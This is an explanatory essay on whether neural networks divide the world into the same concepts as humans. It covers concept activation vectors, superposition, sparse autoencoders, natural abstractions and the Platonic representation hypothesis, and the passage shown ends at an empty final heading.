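# Do Machines Divide the World into the Same Concepts as Humans? Comparing the Bases of Human and Machine Representations

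## What it means for a representation to have a basis

A neural network turns every input into lists of numbers and computes its output from those lists. People describe the same inputs with concepts, such as "striped" for a zebra or "red" for a fire engine. Researchers who compare human and machine representations ask whether the two divide the world into the same pieces. The question matters most in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Researchers in that field often explain a network by looking for human concepts in it, which works only if something in the network matches those concepts. They use a few ideas from linear algebra to state the question precisely.

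### Vectors, spans and projections

A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. For a given picture, each neuron in a layer outputs one number, its activation. A layer of 512 neurons therefore produces a list of 512 numbers for each picture. This list is a vector, which is a point in a space with 512 dimensions, one per neuron. The space is the layer's activation space, and the vector is the layer's representation of the picture. A basis of the space is a set of directions that can be combined to build every point in exactly one way, by taking a certain amount of each and adding the results.

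Rectangles make a case small enough to work out by hand. Take a rectangle 8 units wide and 2 units high. One person records the logarithms (to base 2) of its width and height and writes (3, 1). Another records the logarithms of its area, which is 16, and of its aspect ratio, width divided by height, which is 4, and writes (4, 2). Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, it is easy to convert between the two records:

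log area = log width + log height

log aspect ratio = log width − log height

Half the sum of log area and log aspect ratio gives back log width, and half their difference gives back log height, so the two records contain the same information.

The span of a set of directions is everything you can reach by combining them. Width and height span the plane of rectangles, and so do area and aspect ratio, so the two pairs are different bases with the same span. Log area alone spans only a line. The 8-by-2 rectangle and a 4-by-4 square have the same area, so a description that gives only the area does not distinguish them.

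Projection measures how much of one direction a point contains. Geometrically, we drop a perpendicular from the point to the line along that direction. Arithmetically, we take the dot product of the point's vector and a vector of length one in that direction, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. If a rectangle's coordinates are the logarithms of its width and height, projecting an 8-by-2 rectangle onto the direction along which width and height grow in equal proportion gives a 4-by-4 square, which has the same area but a different shape.

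If a layer has two neurons whose activations are log width and log height, an investigator can add the activations to recover the area of any rectangle exactly. But a network that decides whether a parcel fits through a slot might compare the width with one limit and the height with another, and never compute the sum. Showing that a machine has the information therefore isn't enough to show that it uses our concepts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks such claims on a six-level scale. Showing that a decoder can read a property from the activations ranks below identifying the direction that carries it, and below changing that direction and observing a change in behaviour.

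The basis of human representations is no more obvious. Psychologists disputed for years whether people judge the similarity of two rectangles by width and height or by area and shape.

### A map from machine space to human space

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues formalized the comparison in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They treat the state of a machine as a point in a vector space E_m, whose basis vectors e_m correspond to data such as input features and neural activations. Humans work in a different space, E_h, spanned by vectors e_h that correspond to human concepts. Kim and colleagues describe the e_h as implicit and unknown. They define an interpretation as a function g from E_m to E_h, and call it linear interpretability when g is linear.

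For a machine with neurons for log width and log height, and a person who thinks in area and shape, g is the sum and difference given above, and it is perfect. Kim and colleagues do not expect g to be perfect in general, because it may miss parts of E_m and will never cover every human concept.

Nobody can write down the e_h, so people define a concept, such as stripes, by giving examples of it.

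1. Collect photographs of striped things, and a second set of random photographs.
2. Run both sets through the trained network and record the activations at one chosen layer, so that each photograph becomes a point in activation space.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the striped points from the random ones. Its boundary is a flat surface through the space.
4. Take the vector perpendicular to that surface, on the striped side. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

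The network stays unchanged, and "striped" did not have to be one of its training labels. For one class of images, 30 pictures per concept were enough.

A CAV shows where stripes lie in activation space. Whether the network's verdict of "zebra" depends on them is a further matter, and Kim and colleagues test it with a directional derivative. Let f(x) be the activation vector of picture x, let v be the CAV scaled to length one, and let h be the zebra score that the rest of the network computes from the activations. Move the activations a tiny step ε towards stripes and see how much the score changes per unit of step:

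S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The gradient ∇h lists how sensitive the score is to each neuron, and its dot product with v gives S(x), the sensitivity to the concept. If S(x) is positive, a little more stripedness would raise the zebra score for that picture. The TCAV ("Testing with CAVs") score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive. It ignores the size of S, so a weak influence counts as much as a strong one.

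Any set of pictures yields a CAV, even a random set, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with fresh random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. On the image classifier GoogleNet, this test rejected "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one layer, and "striped" ranked as the most important texture. To check TCAV against a known answer, they also trained networks on pictures of cabs and cucumbers with captions printed in the image, varied how reliable the captions were, and measured how well each network did without the captions. The TCAV scores closely matched the cue, image or caption, that each network had relied on.

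That is good evidence for the method where the investigator already knows the candidate concepts. But the rectangle example shows that a network can get a high score for a concept it does not compute. Suppose widths and heights vary independently and by the same amount, and someone builds a CAV for "large" from examples with a large area. The CAV will point equally along log width and log height, at about (0.71, 0.71). If a network's output depends only on width, its gradient is (1, 0), S is 0.71 for every rectangle, and the TCAV score is 1. The network is sensitive to the human concept because a step towards larger area is partly a step towards greater width.

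### Two overlapping regions

Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV paper, later gave a simpler picture in a 2022 invited talk, summarised in AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022). She described a human and a machine representational space that partly overlap, with many things represented on only one side. Her example from the machine's side was move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol and which commentators found very strange. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), which searches a chess program for knowledge that only the machine has, labels what humans know H and what a machine knows M. The overlap is M∩H, what only humans know is H−M, and what only the machine knows is M−H. The paper uses "representational space" and "knowledge" interchangeably.

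The two circles, H and M, contain less information than E_h and E_m. They show only what each side can represent, which is its span. The 2017 formulation also includes the basis vectors e_h and e_m, from which each side builds its descriptions. In the rectangle case, H and M coincide and M−H is empty, but the two sides still divide the plane differently. Someone who saw only the circles would conclude that there was nothing to translate.

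The two ideas are easy to confuse. In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) used the circles to represent both vocabularies and the concepts they can describe. She illustrated the gap with the Korean word *jeong*, which she explained to an English-speaking audience as more than liking, less than love, never romantic, and slow to grow. Jeong is roughly within the span of English, since a listener can approximate it by combining existing English concepts, but English has no single unit for it. Kim added that truly grasping jeong would take a lot of exposure to Korean culture, so part of it may lie outside the span.

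Claims that a machine has a concept humans lack can be read in the same two ways. Humans may be unable to express the concept, or they may be able to express it only as a long and awkward combination of other concepts. Kim remarked that people can perhaps explain move 37 in retrospect, with pages of detail, but do not know how to generalise it. That sounds more like a concept missing from the human basis than one outside its span.

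### Why single neurons are poor candidates

A machine's neurons are an obvious place to look for its elements. They are the axes of activation space, and many layers apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives these axes a special role in the computation. In an ideal image classifier, each neuron would respond to one property, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give real examples in *Toy Models of Superposition*, including curve detectors in the early layers of the image network InceptionV1. But they find that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

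Sometimes the neurons' axes are just rotated relative to the features the network uses. Suppose a network uses a rectangle's area and aspect ratio, but its two neurons encode log width and log height. The width neuron then becomes more active both when the rectangle grows and when it flattens, so its activity mixes the two features, although nothing is wrong with the representation. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features on perpendicular directions. Rotating the directions by 45 degrees makes every neuron respond to both features, but no information is lost, and rotating them back makes each neuron respond to one feature again.

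Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, is harder to undo. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents with one direction. A space of n dimensions can contain at most n mutually perpendicular directions. But as Elhage and colleagues note, the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, and a network can assign a feature to each of them. Because these directions overlap slightly, the features interfere with each other, so reading off one feature by projection also picks up a little of every overlapping feature that is active on the same input. This seldom does much harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active.

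Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which one neuron represents two features. Feature A adds 1 to the activation when present, and feature B subtracts 1. A decoder that reads positive values as A, negative values as B and zero as neither fails only when both features are present, because they cancel to zero. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², and the decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance in each feature, or about 95% at p = 0.05. The best linear decoder explains 50%, however rare the features are. A layer may therefore represent a human concept even if a linear readout finds little trace of it.

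Elhage and colleagues observed superposition arise in small networks trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. Two axes cannot line up with five features, however they are rotated, so the neurons cannot be the elements of this representation. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks.

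Five directions in a plane are also not a basis in the strict sense, because they can be combined in many ways to reach the same point. Researchers often call such an oversized set a dictionary, and the looser sense of "basis" includes it.

### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons are the wrong elements and nobody knows the right ones, one option is to learn a dictionary from the activations themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that does this. It takes an activation vector x from the network under study and computes one coefficient for each of n dictionary entries, where n is usually much larger than the number of neurons:

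f(x) = ReLU(Wx + b)

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an entry is either absent or present in some positive amount. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation from the dictionary directions d₁ to dₙ and a constant vector c:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + … + fₙ(x)dₙ

In the basic version, training adjusts W, b, c and the directions so as to make the following loss small on average over a large collection of activations:

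L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + … + fₙ(x))

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. A higher λ gives fewer nonzero coefficients and a worse reconstruction. The directions dᵢ are fixed at length one because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the directions. Some later versions replace the penalty with a cap on the number of nonzero coefficients.

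After training, researchers look at the inputs that activate each direction most strongly and try to label the direction. This reverses the order used for concept activation vectors, where researchers start with a human concept and then find a direction for it.

The rectangle example shows how the penalty on coefficients can single out a basis. Suppose we describe each rectangle by how far its log width and log height exceed those of a standard rectangle, and allow the dictionary two directions of length one. If most rectangles are enlarged copies of the standard, a typical point is (1, 1). Building it from width and height gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while building it from the area direction alone gives √2, or about 1.41, so a dictionary of area and aspect ratio has the lower loss. If most rectangles differ from the standard only in width, a typical point is (1, 0). The penalty is then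 1 with width and height and 1.41 with area and aspect ratio, so width and height have the lower loss. Both dictionaries reconstruct the points perfectly, so the better basis depends on the statistics of the data and the assumption that good descriptions are short.

This loss has no term for human concepts or for how later layers use a direction. Shi and colleagues therefore warn that the network may not use a feature that people can describe well. Training runs that differ only in their random starting point can also produce different dictionaries. Still, the method can find a direction that matches no concept people already had. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to define features as properties that humans understand because they wanted to allow for this possibility. They note that a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on some chemical structure that no chemist yet understands.

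### Same span, same basis, same names

The question "Do machines have our concepts?" therefore combines at least three questions, which can have different answers.

The weakest question is whether humans and machines have the same span, meaning that each can combine its own elements to express whatever the other can. Two observers of rectangles have the same span even if one uses width and height and the other uses area and aspect ratio. Experiments that read a human concept out of a network's activations mainly address this question, and they can succeed even if the network never uses the concept.

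Human and machine representations share a basis only if they build their descriptions from the same elements, ignoring order and scale. A shared basis guarantees a shared span, but the rectangles show that representations can share a span without sharing a basis. Testing for a shared basis requires a way to find the human elements, and a way to find the machine's elements without starting from the human ones.

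The strongest question is whether the two sides have the same names, meaning that the words people use refer to the matching elements in the machine. The names can fail to match even when the basis is shared. Suppose a person and a machine both divide rectangles into width and height, and an investigator tests one of the machine's directions using only squares. The direction becomes more active as the squares grow, so the label "size" fits every observation, but the direction represents width. An element may also have no word at all. *Position* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that humans and machines have differing concepts and argues that existing human vocabulary is not enough to understand AI. It proposes neologisms, new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for precise human concepts that people want to teach machines. Such a word is useful only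 if it refers to a reasonably stable element.

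## The view that the world fixes the decomposition

Several groups of researchers hold a version of the view that the elements of a description come from the thing described. They expect capable learners to end up with the same concepts because those concepts are already present in the structure of the data, and a learner that misses them will predict badly or waste effort. If this view is right, a new word for a machine concept has something stable to refer to.

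In interpretability, the idea goes back at least to *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues about the parts of image-recognition networks. They conjectured that similar features, and similar circuits connecting them, form in different networks trained on different tasks, and called this universality. They had found a handful of features, such as curve detectors, in several networks of different designs, but treated this evidence as only suggestive. Universality is a claim about the basis as well as the span, since it predicts that the same individual detectors will recur, but it doesn't explain why they should.

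### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an explanation called the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a summary of a system that leaves out most of the detail and keeps what helps to predict other things. The hypothesis combines three claims, some of which could be true without the others.

One claim about the physical world is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away takes far fewer numbers to write down than the system itself. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, gives the example of a wheel. Describing every atom in it would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but its shape, its rotation and a few other properties are enough to predict how it interacts with everything else. Wentworth's explanation is that noise and chaos wipe out the remaining detail. When balls bounce around in a closed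 box, a tiny uncertainty about one ball's angle grows with every collision. After a while, the starting arrangement helps to predict only the quantities that collisions conserve, such as the total energy.

Another claim is that learners with a wide variety of designs will find roughly the same summaries. The remaining claim is that these summaries are the concepts people already use, such as "wheel" and "tree". Wentworth regards the claims about the world and about human concepts as empirical, and hopes to prove at least part of the claim about learners.

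Evidence for one claim need not support the others. The success of physics shows that we can summarise the world compactly, but not that a neural network will find the physicist's summary. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, which they could not do unless they had already narrowed down what a word might refer to. This is good evidence that humans share concepts with each other, but much weaker evidence about machines, because babies have the same type of brain as the adults who teach them.

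### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell also supply the most developed mathematics for the hypothesis. They start from the problem that two models can make exactly the same predictions with quite different internal variables, or latents. A latent is a quantity, not directly observed, that a model uses to explain observations, as someone might use temperature to explain the motion of molecules.

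Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural over these parts if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once you know Λ, neither part tells you anything more about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: you can work out Λ from either part alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Each condition is easy to meet without the other. Setting Λ to all of X₁ satisfies mediation, and setting it to a constant satisfies redundancy. Meeting both is hard, because mediation requires Λ to contain everything the parts have in common and redundancy requires it to contain nothing else. The standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. We can estimate it from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, knowing the molecules in one chunk doesn't help us predict those in a distant chunk.

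In practice the conditions usually hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a single toss of a fair coin. In their worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times (X₁) and notes which face came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips (X₂).

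The bias mediates exactly, since anyone who knew it would learn nothing about the second batch from the first. The majority face is almost redundant, because both batches usually have the same one. After seeing one batch, Carol has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority face in the other. A rough calculation explains this figure. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, and about 6% of the possible coins are that close to fair. For those coins, the majority face in the other batch is almost equally likely to be heads or tails, so the uncertainty is close to one bit, and the average over all coins is about 0.06 bits.

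The central theorem is that a mediator determines every redundant variable. The bias is the only connection between the two batches, so it must already contain anything that both batches reveal. For Carol, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority face to within about 0.12 bits, twice the redundancy error.

Neither variable is a perfect natural latent. The majority face does not mediate, because a first batch with 510 heads and one with 900 have the same majority but lead us to expect very different second batches. The bias is not perfectly redundant, because the two batches give slightly different estimates of it. If X₁ and X₂ were single flips, the bias would fail the redundancy condition badly, since one flip gives very little information about it. Whether a variable is natural therefore depends on how we divide the observations into parts.

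### What the theorem guarantees for two agents

Suppose that Alice and Bob have each learned a model of the same observations. Wentworth and Lorell make three assumptions:

1. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂.
2. They agree on how to divide the observations into X₁ and X₂.
3. The latent in each model mediates between the two parts.

Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of whatever latent Bob uses if and only if hers is natural. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. Both results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

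The "if" part follows from the central theorem, because Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant. For the "only if" part, Bob may use all of X₁ as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates. Alice's latent can then be a function of his only if she can determine it from X₁ alone. Bob could also have used X₂, so she must be able to determine it from X₂ alone as well, which gives the redundancy condition.

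The proof also shows that the theorem requires little of Bob. If his latent is the list of the first 1,000 flips, he can work out the majority face or estimate the bias from it, but his model has no separate element for either. One of Alice's concepts can therefore be in Bob's span, counting nonlinear combinations, without being in his basis. Wentworth and Lorell give informal reasons to expect more than this. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that has to cope with unreliable inputs should tend to track it. Both arguments are plausible for neural networks, but they are intuitions about learners that the theorem does not cover.

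Even if Alice and Bob both have natural latents, their bases can differ. Suppose we have a stack of wooden panels sawn to the same unknown size. We can measure the width and height from any panel, and once we know them, we can't learn anything about one panel from the grain of another, so the pair (width, height) is a natural latent over the panels. The pair (area, aspect ratio) is also a natural latent, and mathematically the same one, because we can calculate either pair from the other.

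To single out width and height, we need parts of the world that share one without the other, such as the pieces of a picture frame. The top and bottom pieces share the frame's width, and the two side pieces share its height. Width is a natural latent over the top and bottom pieces, but area is not, because the top piece gives no information about the frame's height. Someone who handled many frames would have a reason to use width and height as separate elements. Natural latents could lead to a shared basis in this way, but only for agents that compare the same parts of the world.

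Wentworth answers that physics supplies the parts. Causes act locally, he argues, so it makes no sense to use variables that combine five distant patches of space. Critics have replied that physicists often describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes all the particles together. A natural latent may also not exist, since an exact one requires that X₁ and X₂ each determine some quantity with certainty and are independent once we know it.

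*Natural abstractions*, an entry in an overview of AI safety research, estimates that the research programme has one to ten full-time researchers. AISafety.info acknowledges that the wider hypothesis still has no good technical definition.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar view by looking at neural networks. It proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data and for different purposes are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and texts are the shadows, and the networks recover the reality that casts them. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examines how far networks have converged, but the theory can be assessed separately from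 that question.

Huh and colleagues describe three pressures towards convergence. The first is generality, because each added task rules out some of the representations that were good enough for the others. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to approximate it. The third is simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many convoluted ways, but training favours simple fits, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this bias grows with network size.

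To work out where the pressures might lead, they imagine an idealized world made of discrete events. Each sensor, such as a camera or a person writing captions, turns every event into a distinct observation, so no information gets lost. A contrastive learner then learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. It gives each observation a vector and scores a pair by the dot product of the two vectors. Under suitable conditions, the best possible scores are:

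f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

P(a, b) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of a and b. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, and it is positive when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. Suppose waves and sand each make up 10% of the observations. By chance, they would form 1% of pairs. If they form 4% of nearby pairs, the ratio is 4 and the PMI, to base 2, is 2.

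The table of dot products for all pairs is called the kernel. Since each event has exactly one picture and one caption, the picture of waves appears as often as its caption and near the same things. So a learner that sees only pictures will arrive at the same kernel as one that sees only captions. This is about the strongest case for the world's contribution, because the two learners share no data and still get the same structure from the statistics of the world.

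The proof assumes that observations lose no information, but Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations lose some. For example, words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see how an image could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that two representations can align only as far as their inputs share information. The exact result also requires the world to be smooth in a sense they call "somewhat strict".

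Other researchers doubt that the hypothesis identifies a clear endpoint for convergence. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The PMI kernel partly answers this objection, because a representation can reproduce the kernel exactly. But Huh and colleagues offer it as only one candidate, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what the "Platonic object" is.

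### Why a shared kernel leaves the basis open

Suppose the argument works perfectly and two networks have identical kernels. They could still have different bases, because dot products don't change under rotation. If R is a rotation matrix, then RᵀR is the identity, and so:

(R f(a)) · (R f(b)) = f(a)ᵀ RᵀR f(b) = f(a) · f(b)

With the base-2 logs of width and height as coordinates, an 8-by-2 rectangle is (3, 1) and a 2-by-4 rectangle is (1, 2), and their dot product is 3 + 2 = 5. If the axes are instead log area and log aspect ratio, scaled to length one, the coordinates become (4/√2, 2/√2) and (3/√2, −1/√2), and the dot product is (12 − 2)/2, which is again 5. This change of axes involves a reflection, which also leaves dot products unchanged. A kernel records how similar the rectangles are, but not whether the network uses width and height or area and aspect ratio.

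Adding more tasks does not solve this if each task uses a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, because rotating the weights along with the representation leaves every answer the same. Weight decay, a common way of favouring simple networks, penalizes the squared size of the weights, which rotation also leaves unchanged. The pressures towards convergence can therefore narrow down the geometry without fixing the axes, unless something else in the network or its training fixes them.

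Huh and colleagues built one layout of colours from how often pixel colours occur near each other in photographs, and others from language models. They found that all of these layouts roughly matched one based on human perception. Before comparing the layouts, they rotated, shifted, rescaled and flipped them to get the best fit. This is a sensible way to compare distances between colours, but it removes any evidence about whether the layouts have the same axes.

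*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the Platonic hypothesis as convergence "up to some transform" and adds sparsity, the idea that each input involves only a few elements, as a separate hypothesis. Methods that learn dictionaries, such as sparse autoencoders, rely on sparsity. Anyone who argues from the Platonic hypothesis to shared concepts has to defend it too.

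Even if the axes were shared, we would still have to determine what they refer to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on covariance cannot solve the disjunction problem, an old puzzle in philosophy of mind. For example, a state that responds to horses and also, on dark nights, to cows could represent horses or horses-or-cows-at-night, and correlations alone cannot determine which.

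### Convergence through shared pressures

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, offers a different account of why learners might agree, borrowing the idea of convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies because both had to move quickly through water. The similarity also depends on shared traits, such as a spine. Squid, which hunt in the same water but have no spine, look very different.

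On this account, learners converge when they have similar data and face similar pressures. The most general pressure is to save computation, which favors compression. Treating an apple as a single object with a position and a momentum takes far less computation than tracking about 10²⁵ quantities, so according to the essay, most learners should have something like the concept of an object. Other concepts depend on more specific similarities. Aliens that live at our scale would probably have concepts for liquids and containers, but they might need to study Earth before they had concepts for chairs or promises.

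The essay's main evidence comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier labels photographs of apples as people do, but a barely visible change to the pixels can make it confidently label an apple a toaster. Its concept of an apple matches ours on ordinary photographs but differs elsewhere. Researchers then trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers across them. To fool these classifiers, they had to make changes that people could recognize, such as adding a dark outline to a cloud so that it looked like a mountain.

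This shows that a learner's design affects which concept it finds, even when both learners are trained on images from the internet. But the result also fits the natural abstractions view, since a defender could reply that the first classifier was worse at recognizing apples and that its concepts became more human as it improved.

The difference between the two hypotheses depends on how much learners must have in common to form the same abstractions. One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argued that the relevant pressures, to predict well and to use resources efficiently, are close to universal. If those pressures are enough, convergent and natural abstractions differ little in practice. The natural abstraction hypothesis is much less interesting if learners also need similar eyes, bodies or goals.

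Another commenter argued that if concepts are clusters, they depend on the choice of axes, or basis. Colours that form a tight cluster when described by amounts of red, green and blue may be scattered when described by hue, saturation and lightness. Someone replied that natural abstraction research uses information theory, which doesn't depend on axes. This keeps the theory from relying on an arbitrary choice, but a definition that gives the same result for every choice of axes can't be used to determine which axes a mind uses.

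### Two cameras and one world

The post *Abstractions are not Natural* challenges the natural abstraction hypothesis with a simple case. Two agents have the same goals and explore the same world, but one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. Only the first develops a concept of blue. Defenders would presumably reply that the hypothesis applies only to agents with similar senses.

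The post argues that defenders will need more exceptions of this kind. In its main example, an agent moves a cursor around a 6-by-6 grid and flips pixels between black and white. One agent earns points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, it can store a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels, but if it has to use a short program, it will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". Another agent, with equally little memory, earns points for a white rim and a black centre, and will probably develop "rim" and "centre" instead. So to form the same concepts, agents need similar constraints and goals as well as similar senses and surroundings. With all these conditions added, the post says, the hypothesis is close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

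A defender replied in the comments and accepted only one of these conditions, that the agents share mostly the same environment. In the defender's view, different senses wouldn't stop a sufficiently capable agent from forming the same concepts. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but we developed concepts for both once we could detect them. Different goals and constraints don't matter either, provided that they reward general-purpose abilities and the agent acquires them. An agent can avoid natural abstractions by simulating the world in full detail, which is correct but takes an enormous amount of computation, or by using concepts that need little computation but are wrong. The defender claims that reasoning that is both correct and computationally efficient uses natural abstractions.

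This reply weakens the camera case, because an agent with a black-and-white camera could build a prism, measure wavelengths and discover what distinguishes blue light. It would still have no obvious reason to draw the boundary of "blue" where humans do. That boundary depends partly on human eyes, so wavelength is a better candidate for a natural abstraction than blue is.

The pixel game is harder to dismiss. If every pixel starts out black or white at random, independently of the others, no part of the grid reveals anything about any other part, so the only natural latent over the starting grid is a constant, which contains no information. "Top half" and "rim" are still useful because of the agents' goals. A commenter pointed out that if both agents played on one board, each would need the other's concepts to predict its moves. But then the concepts would be in the world only because it contained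 an agent with particular goals. Many human concepts may be like this. A weed is a plant that a gardener doesn't want, and a learner that knew everything about plants but nothing about gardeners would have no reason to group weeds together.

The defender said that the hypothesis still rules some things out even if we grant the replies. It would count against the hypothesis if capable, general-purpose agents in the same environment failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed. The defender also expects the natural abstractions in an environment to form a discrete set. Weaker agents may use only some of them, but agents should not use a continuum of alternatives. For example, among agents that deal with wheels, some might track rotation speed, some temperature and some both. But we should not find different agents tracking different blends of the two, such as speed times temperature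 or speed times the square of temperature.

This is a prediction about bases, and it goes beyond what the natural latents theorem and the PMI result establish. Researchers could test it by training agents with many different goals in one rich environment and checking whether their internal variables fall into a few distinct groups. They would have to measure each agent's general ability before looking at its concepts. Otherwise, a defender could dismiss any agent with unfamiliar concepts as not yet capable enough, and no result would count against the hypothesis.

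## The view that machines hold concepts humans lack

Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, machines could find some of the world's abstractions before humans do. Been Kim and her co-authors expect a larger gap, because machines differ from people in many ways that could shape their concepts. In *Model Interpretability & Editing*, a lecture at Stanford, Kim (2023) compared an AI system to a gifted but strange colleague who has different values and experiences and may not care about survival as much as we do. In her talk on alignment later that year, Kim added that even people from different cultures all have families and want to survive, which humans and machines don't have in common. Training can differ just as much, as with DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and, according to AIhub, never saw a human play.

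None of this proves that the concepts differ. A defender of natural abstractions would say that learners with different goals can still reach the same concepts, and Kim's own team has found some overlap. People shown only the three corners of a triangle tend to see the whole triangle, and neural networks can do this too, but only once they have learned to generalise. Kim therefore needs evidence that machines also have concepts humans lack. She relies on machines' superhuman play and on the poor record of attempts to explain machines in human terms.

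### What move 37 shows

AlphaGo played move 37 in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. A commenter on the forum post *What was so great about Move 37* recalls that Redmond, the expert on the live broadcast, put the stone on his display board and then moved it because he assumed someone had entered the move wrongly. The move resembled a shoulder hit, a familiar shape in which a player places a stone diagonally above an opponent's, but it was further from the edge than usual. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that AlphaGo may have recognised a general pattern that no human had thought of, and they place that pattern in M−H, the set of concepts that machines have and humans lack.

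Kim said at Stanford that the move turned the game around. Another commenter on the forum post, who claims to be the main developer of the Go program KataGo, disagrees. In the evaluations of today's stronger programs, the move barely changed either side's prospects, Lee's reply was fine, and AlphaGo had other moves about as good. The move also did not take deep search to find, since a recent KataGo network gives it about a 25% share of its preferences before any search. The developer says the sequences that follow are not too complicated, and the hard part is sensing whether the resulting shapes will prove useful over the next 50 to 100 moves, a sense that professionals in 2016 lacked.

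This account supports part of Kim's case. The network's judgement went beyond the professionals', and the developer doubts that anyone could usefully put it into words. But the account doesn't show that AlphaGo had a *concept* they lacked. Go players already had the term "shoulder hit" and could describe the position, but they misjudged how much the move was worth there. A network could get that right by weighing hundreds of familiar features slightly better than a professional does, without using any new ones. The developer also places the move on a continuum with moves by top professionals that strong amateurs would never consider, and nobody concludes from those moves that top professionals have concepts beyond human grasp.

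### Forcing machines into human terms

Kim also draws evidence from her own field, arguing that interpretability researchers, herself included, "shoehorned" machines into human vocabulary. Her main example is the saliency map, which gives each pixel of a picture a number for its importance to the network's prediction. In 2018 she and her colleagues randomised a trained network's weights, which made its predictions meaningless, and found that they could not tell the new saliency maps from the old ones. They later proved that some very popular methods of this type are no better than guessing for inferring how the output responds to a feature. Kim thinks researchers chose pixels because people can see them, and so pretended that M was the same as H.

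The results don't establish that diagnosis. If a map looks the same whether or not the network has learned anything, we can't use it to determine whether the network's concepts are human or foreign. Kim's own remedy is to change the feature slightly, many times, and record how the output changes. That requires no new vocabulary, which suggests that the researchers' problem was poor measurement.

Two other cases fit her argument better. Kim, in *Google Brain researcher Been Kim envisions a scientific approach to interpretability*, cites a team at the University of Tübingen who found that neural networks rely more on texture, such as an elephant's skin, than on shape. An investigator who sees highlighted pixels along an elephant's outline might wrongly conclude that the network recognised the shape. The other case, from the Stanford lecture, concerns a method for finding the layer where a language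 model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Researchers used this method to justify rewriting facts by editing a particular layer. Kim's team found that the editing worked, but its success had no correlation with where the method located the fact. The idea that a fact is stored in one place may be a human assumption that doesn't suit the model. Kim said she still didn't understand the result.

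Human categories can mislead us about a network, but the right categories may still be ones we already have, such as texture.

### The case for new words

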